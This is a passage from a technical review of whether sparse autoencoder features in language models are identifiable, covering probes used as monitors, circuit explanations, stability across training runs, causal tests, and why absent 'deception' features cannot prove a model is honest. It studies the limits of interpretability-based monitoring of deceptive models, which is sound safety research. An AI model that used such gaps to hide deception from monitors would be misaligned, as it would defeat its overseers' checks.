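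Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so it may change the coordinates much less than retraining from scratch does. In both cases, the company can test the monitor directly by running labelled examples through the new model. With enough examples, it can train a new probe and doesn't need a map.

### Explaining a circuit

A circuit explanation names the features that take part in a computation and describes how they affect one another. It requires the feature directions within one model to be identifiable up to order and scale. It also requires stable codes, because the explanation of a prompt depends on which dictionary entries are active, and a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes.

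Suppose an SAE has learned an "animal" entry that is inactive on dogs. A circuit diagram built with this SAE for "The dog barked" would have no animal feature, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't treat the dog as an animal. An SAE with separate "dog" and "animal" entries, both active on dogs, would suggest the opposite.

The arbitrary scale can also cause mistakes. Doubling the length of a direction *w* and halving the feature's strength leaves the feature's contribution unchanged. But if a diagram measures the connection between *w* and a later step's weights *v* by *w*·*v* alone, the feature will look twice as influential. Multiplying *w*·*v* by the feature's strength, or giving every dictionary vector the same length, avoids the problem.

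The features must also be part of the network's own computation. Barez and colleagues cite a test that replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer transformer with sparse features trained to imitate them. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single prompt by adding correction terms, but these terms aren't features, so part of the computation remains unexplained.

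### Claiming that a model lacks a feature

Showing that a model has no deception feature is the most demanding of the five uses. It requires a complete list of what the model represents and a reason to believe the list is complete, whereas one direction is enough to show that the model has such a feature. Some researchers have proposed "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. Smith objects that this assumes every representation is an explicit direction with a meaning people can understand.

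Rare features are the most likely to be missing from such a list. Song and colleagues matched the entries of TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M. The rarest entries, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. A feature for a rare kind of deception would be among the poorly matched entries, if the SAE had an entry for it at all.

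A complete list of feature directions could still leave out some of the reasons for a system's behavior. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, the network may not represent the reason anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, but the example shows that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a feature.

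Barez and colleagues add that an SAE is a simplified stand-in for the model, so failing to find deception in the SAE doesn't show that the model lacks it. A researcher can still make weaker claims, such as that a probe trained on a particular set of labelled texts detected no deception.

### Comparing two models

Input-output behaviour is enough to tell whether two models give the same answers, but telling whether they have the same features requires identifying their feature directions up to a common map and checking that a map this flexible wouldn't fit unrelated models equally well.

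Models that work differently can look the same if only their behaviour is tested. The earlier network for multiplying *p* and *q* read *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, and a variant read 2*p* + *q*/2 and 2*p* − *q*/2. When both inputs are between −0.8 and 0.8, each network's output is within 1/16 of the product. At *p* = *q* = 2, where the product is 4, the first network outputs 2.5 and the variant outputs 1.5. A test set of small inputs would hardly distinguish them, but comparing the directions they read would show that they work differently.

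### Stability as a minimum requirement

Song and colleagues argue that agreement between SAE runs should be a prerequisite for most other claims. If each run produces different entries, researchers have to relabel the dictionary every time, and nobody can replicate a circuit built from an earlier one. Agreement also matters when a company trains an SAE on private data. Outsiders can't inspect the data, but they have more reason to trust a feature that several runs found.

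Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses and argue that poor agreement between runs implies poor recovery of the truth.

That argument doesn't hold for a dictionary with more entries than there are true features. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the data had 80 true features and each SAE had 160 entries. The best-matching entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true directions, but two runs had an average of only 0.77 with each other. Each run learned good copies of the true directions, but the extra entries differed between runs. Low agreement is a reason to look more closely at individual entries, but it doesn't prove that an SAE missed the features.

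*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that high agreement doesn't validate a feature's meaning either. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched entries' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3, and pairs with the least similar averaged 1.7. Labels can therefore carry over from one run to another whether or not they are correct.

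### Known concepts and causal effects

Comparing entries with concepts people already have tests them against a standard outside the SAE. This comparison would catch the "starts with S" entry that misses "short", even if every run produced the same error.

Nelson and colleagues reply that nobody has a list of the true concepts. Smith doubts there is a natural list. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of many breeds, and it isn't clear whether "greyhound" should count separately. The loop counter would also fail a test based on known concepts, although the program depends on it. And if researchers know the concept in advance, they can often find it with a supervised probe and don't need the dictionary.

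A third standard is whether a feature affects the network's computation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits. What these have in common is that researchers can intervene on them. Barez and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Necessity:** removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses.
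- **Sufficiency:** activating only this feature produces the behaviour.
- **Specificity:** the effect matches the concept and nothing else.

Passing one causal test doesn't establish what role a feature plays. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, and that the model uses it to judge sentiment. A direction that makes the model write cheerful words might make its reviews more positive even if the model doesn't use it to judge the reviews it reads.

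Causal tests also require a choice of concepts. Suppose that pushing along "French" raises a French score by 2, pushing along "past tense" raises a past-tense score by 2, and the effects add. Pushing equally far along an equal mixture of the two directions raises each score by 1.41. The mixture fails the specificity test if the concepts are "French" and "past tense", but passes if "French past tense" counts as a concept. A test can avoid relying on such labels only by comparing the network's response to a direction with its response to mixtures, as the perturbation experiments on Gemma-2-9B did.

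### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Researchers usually label an SAE entry by collecting texts that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that this shows when an entry is active but not what it does. They compare the entry's encoder weights with the token embeddings to find which tokens activate it, and its decoder vector with the output matrix to find which tokens it promotes. They also compare the decoder vector with the next attention layer's query and key matrices to find how the entry directs attention. Each comparison produces a score from two sets of weights for the same residual stream, so a global rotation of that stream leaves the score unchanged.

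In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of entries promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Liu and Deng then removed such entries from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the score of each entry's most associated token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the entry changed the score more than removing a comparable entry without a coherent group. Some of this gap follows from the selection, because they chose entries whose decoder vectors align with particular tokens' output vectors.

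Other entries mainly affected attention. In each layer and model tested, removing an entry that concentrates attention on a few targets changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing a matched entry. A description based only on the texts that activate such an entry could easily miss this role.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* calls for a stronger kind of identifiability, in which a model's features are a property of its weights that researchers can recognise without the full dataset, as they can in toy models. Liu and Deng's scores can be computed without text, but the directions they score came from SAEs trained on text. They compared SAE entries only with other SAE entries, so their results don't show whether the weights favour an entry over mixtures of entries.

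### What survives every change of coordinates

A more radical proposal treats structure as meaningful only if it stays the same under every reversible change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones, as long as the next layer undoes the change. Feature directions don't meet this standard, and little other structure does.

Near any one activation, a smooth layer behaves approximately like a matrix *A*. Changing the coordinates before and after the layer turns *A* into *MAN*, where *M* and *N* can be any invertible matrices. We can choose *M* and *N* so that *MAN* has ones in the first *r* diagonal positions and zeros everywhere else, where *r* is the rank of *A*. For example, dividing the first output by 2 and the second by 5 turns the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 5) into the identity. Only the rank, which is the number of independent quantities the layer passes on, stays the same under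 all such coordinate changes.

Some large-scale facts also stay the same when the coordinates change, such as whether the inputs that give a particular output form one connected piece or two. But suitable coordinates can make any layer sparse, so a researcher would learn nothing about the network by finding a sparse description.

To keep more structure, researchers have to restrict which changes count as harmless. They can require the network to keep its architecture. Under RMSNorm with a single gain, this leaves only angle-preserving maps of the residual stream. They can also reject coordinates that a tiny change in the weights would alter drastically. Feature directions are therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of allowed changes, but normalisation and the neurons' thresholds give a reason for that choice.

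### Usefulness without canonical units

Smith separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. He considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one probably false. He uses "strong feature hypothesis" for the strong hypothesis combined with the assumption that each direction has one human-understandable meaning.

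One of his arguments is a regress. Suppose a network moves a knight correctly in chess because it stores a representation of the rule. Something must then apply the rule, and if that also requires a stored representation, the regress never ends. At some point, the network must apply a rule correctly without storing a representation of how to apply it.

Smith also thinks that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. When he examined how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several SAE entries seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. A single label for each entry would have hidden what it did in that circuit.

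In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". He now regards SAEs as useful for approximation and exploration, but not for finding a model's true variables. On this view, two dictionaries can differ and both be useful.

Song and colleagues accept that a single run can be useful for exploration, but reply that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability, and that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Smith could accept both points, since neither implies that the stable parts are the network's true variables. But usefulness is too weak a test for some claims. A vector that makes a model polite is useful, but it doesn't show how the model normally produces polite answers.

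Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. They also describe work that makes features easier to identify by fine-tuning the model together with an SAE. The training pushes the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular, which makes each activation's code unique. The features then describe the fine-tuned model, which may work differently from the original.
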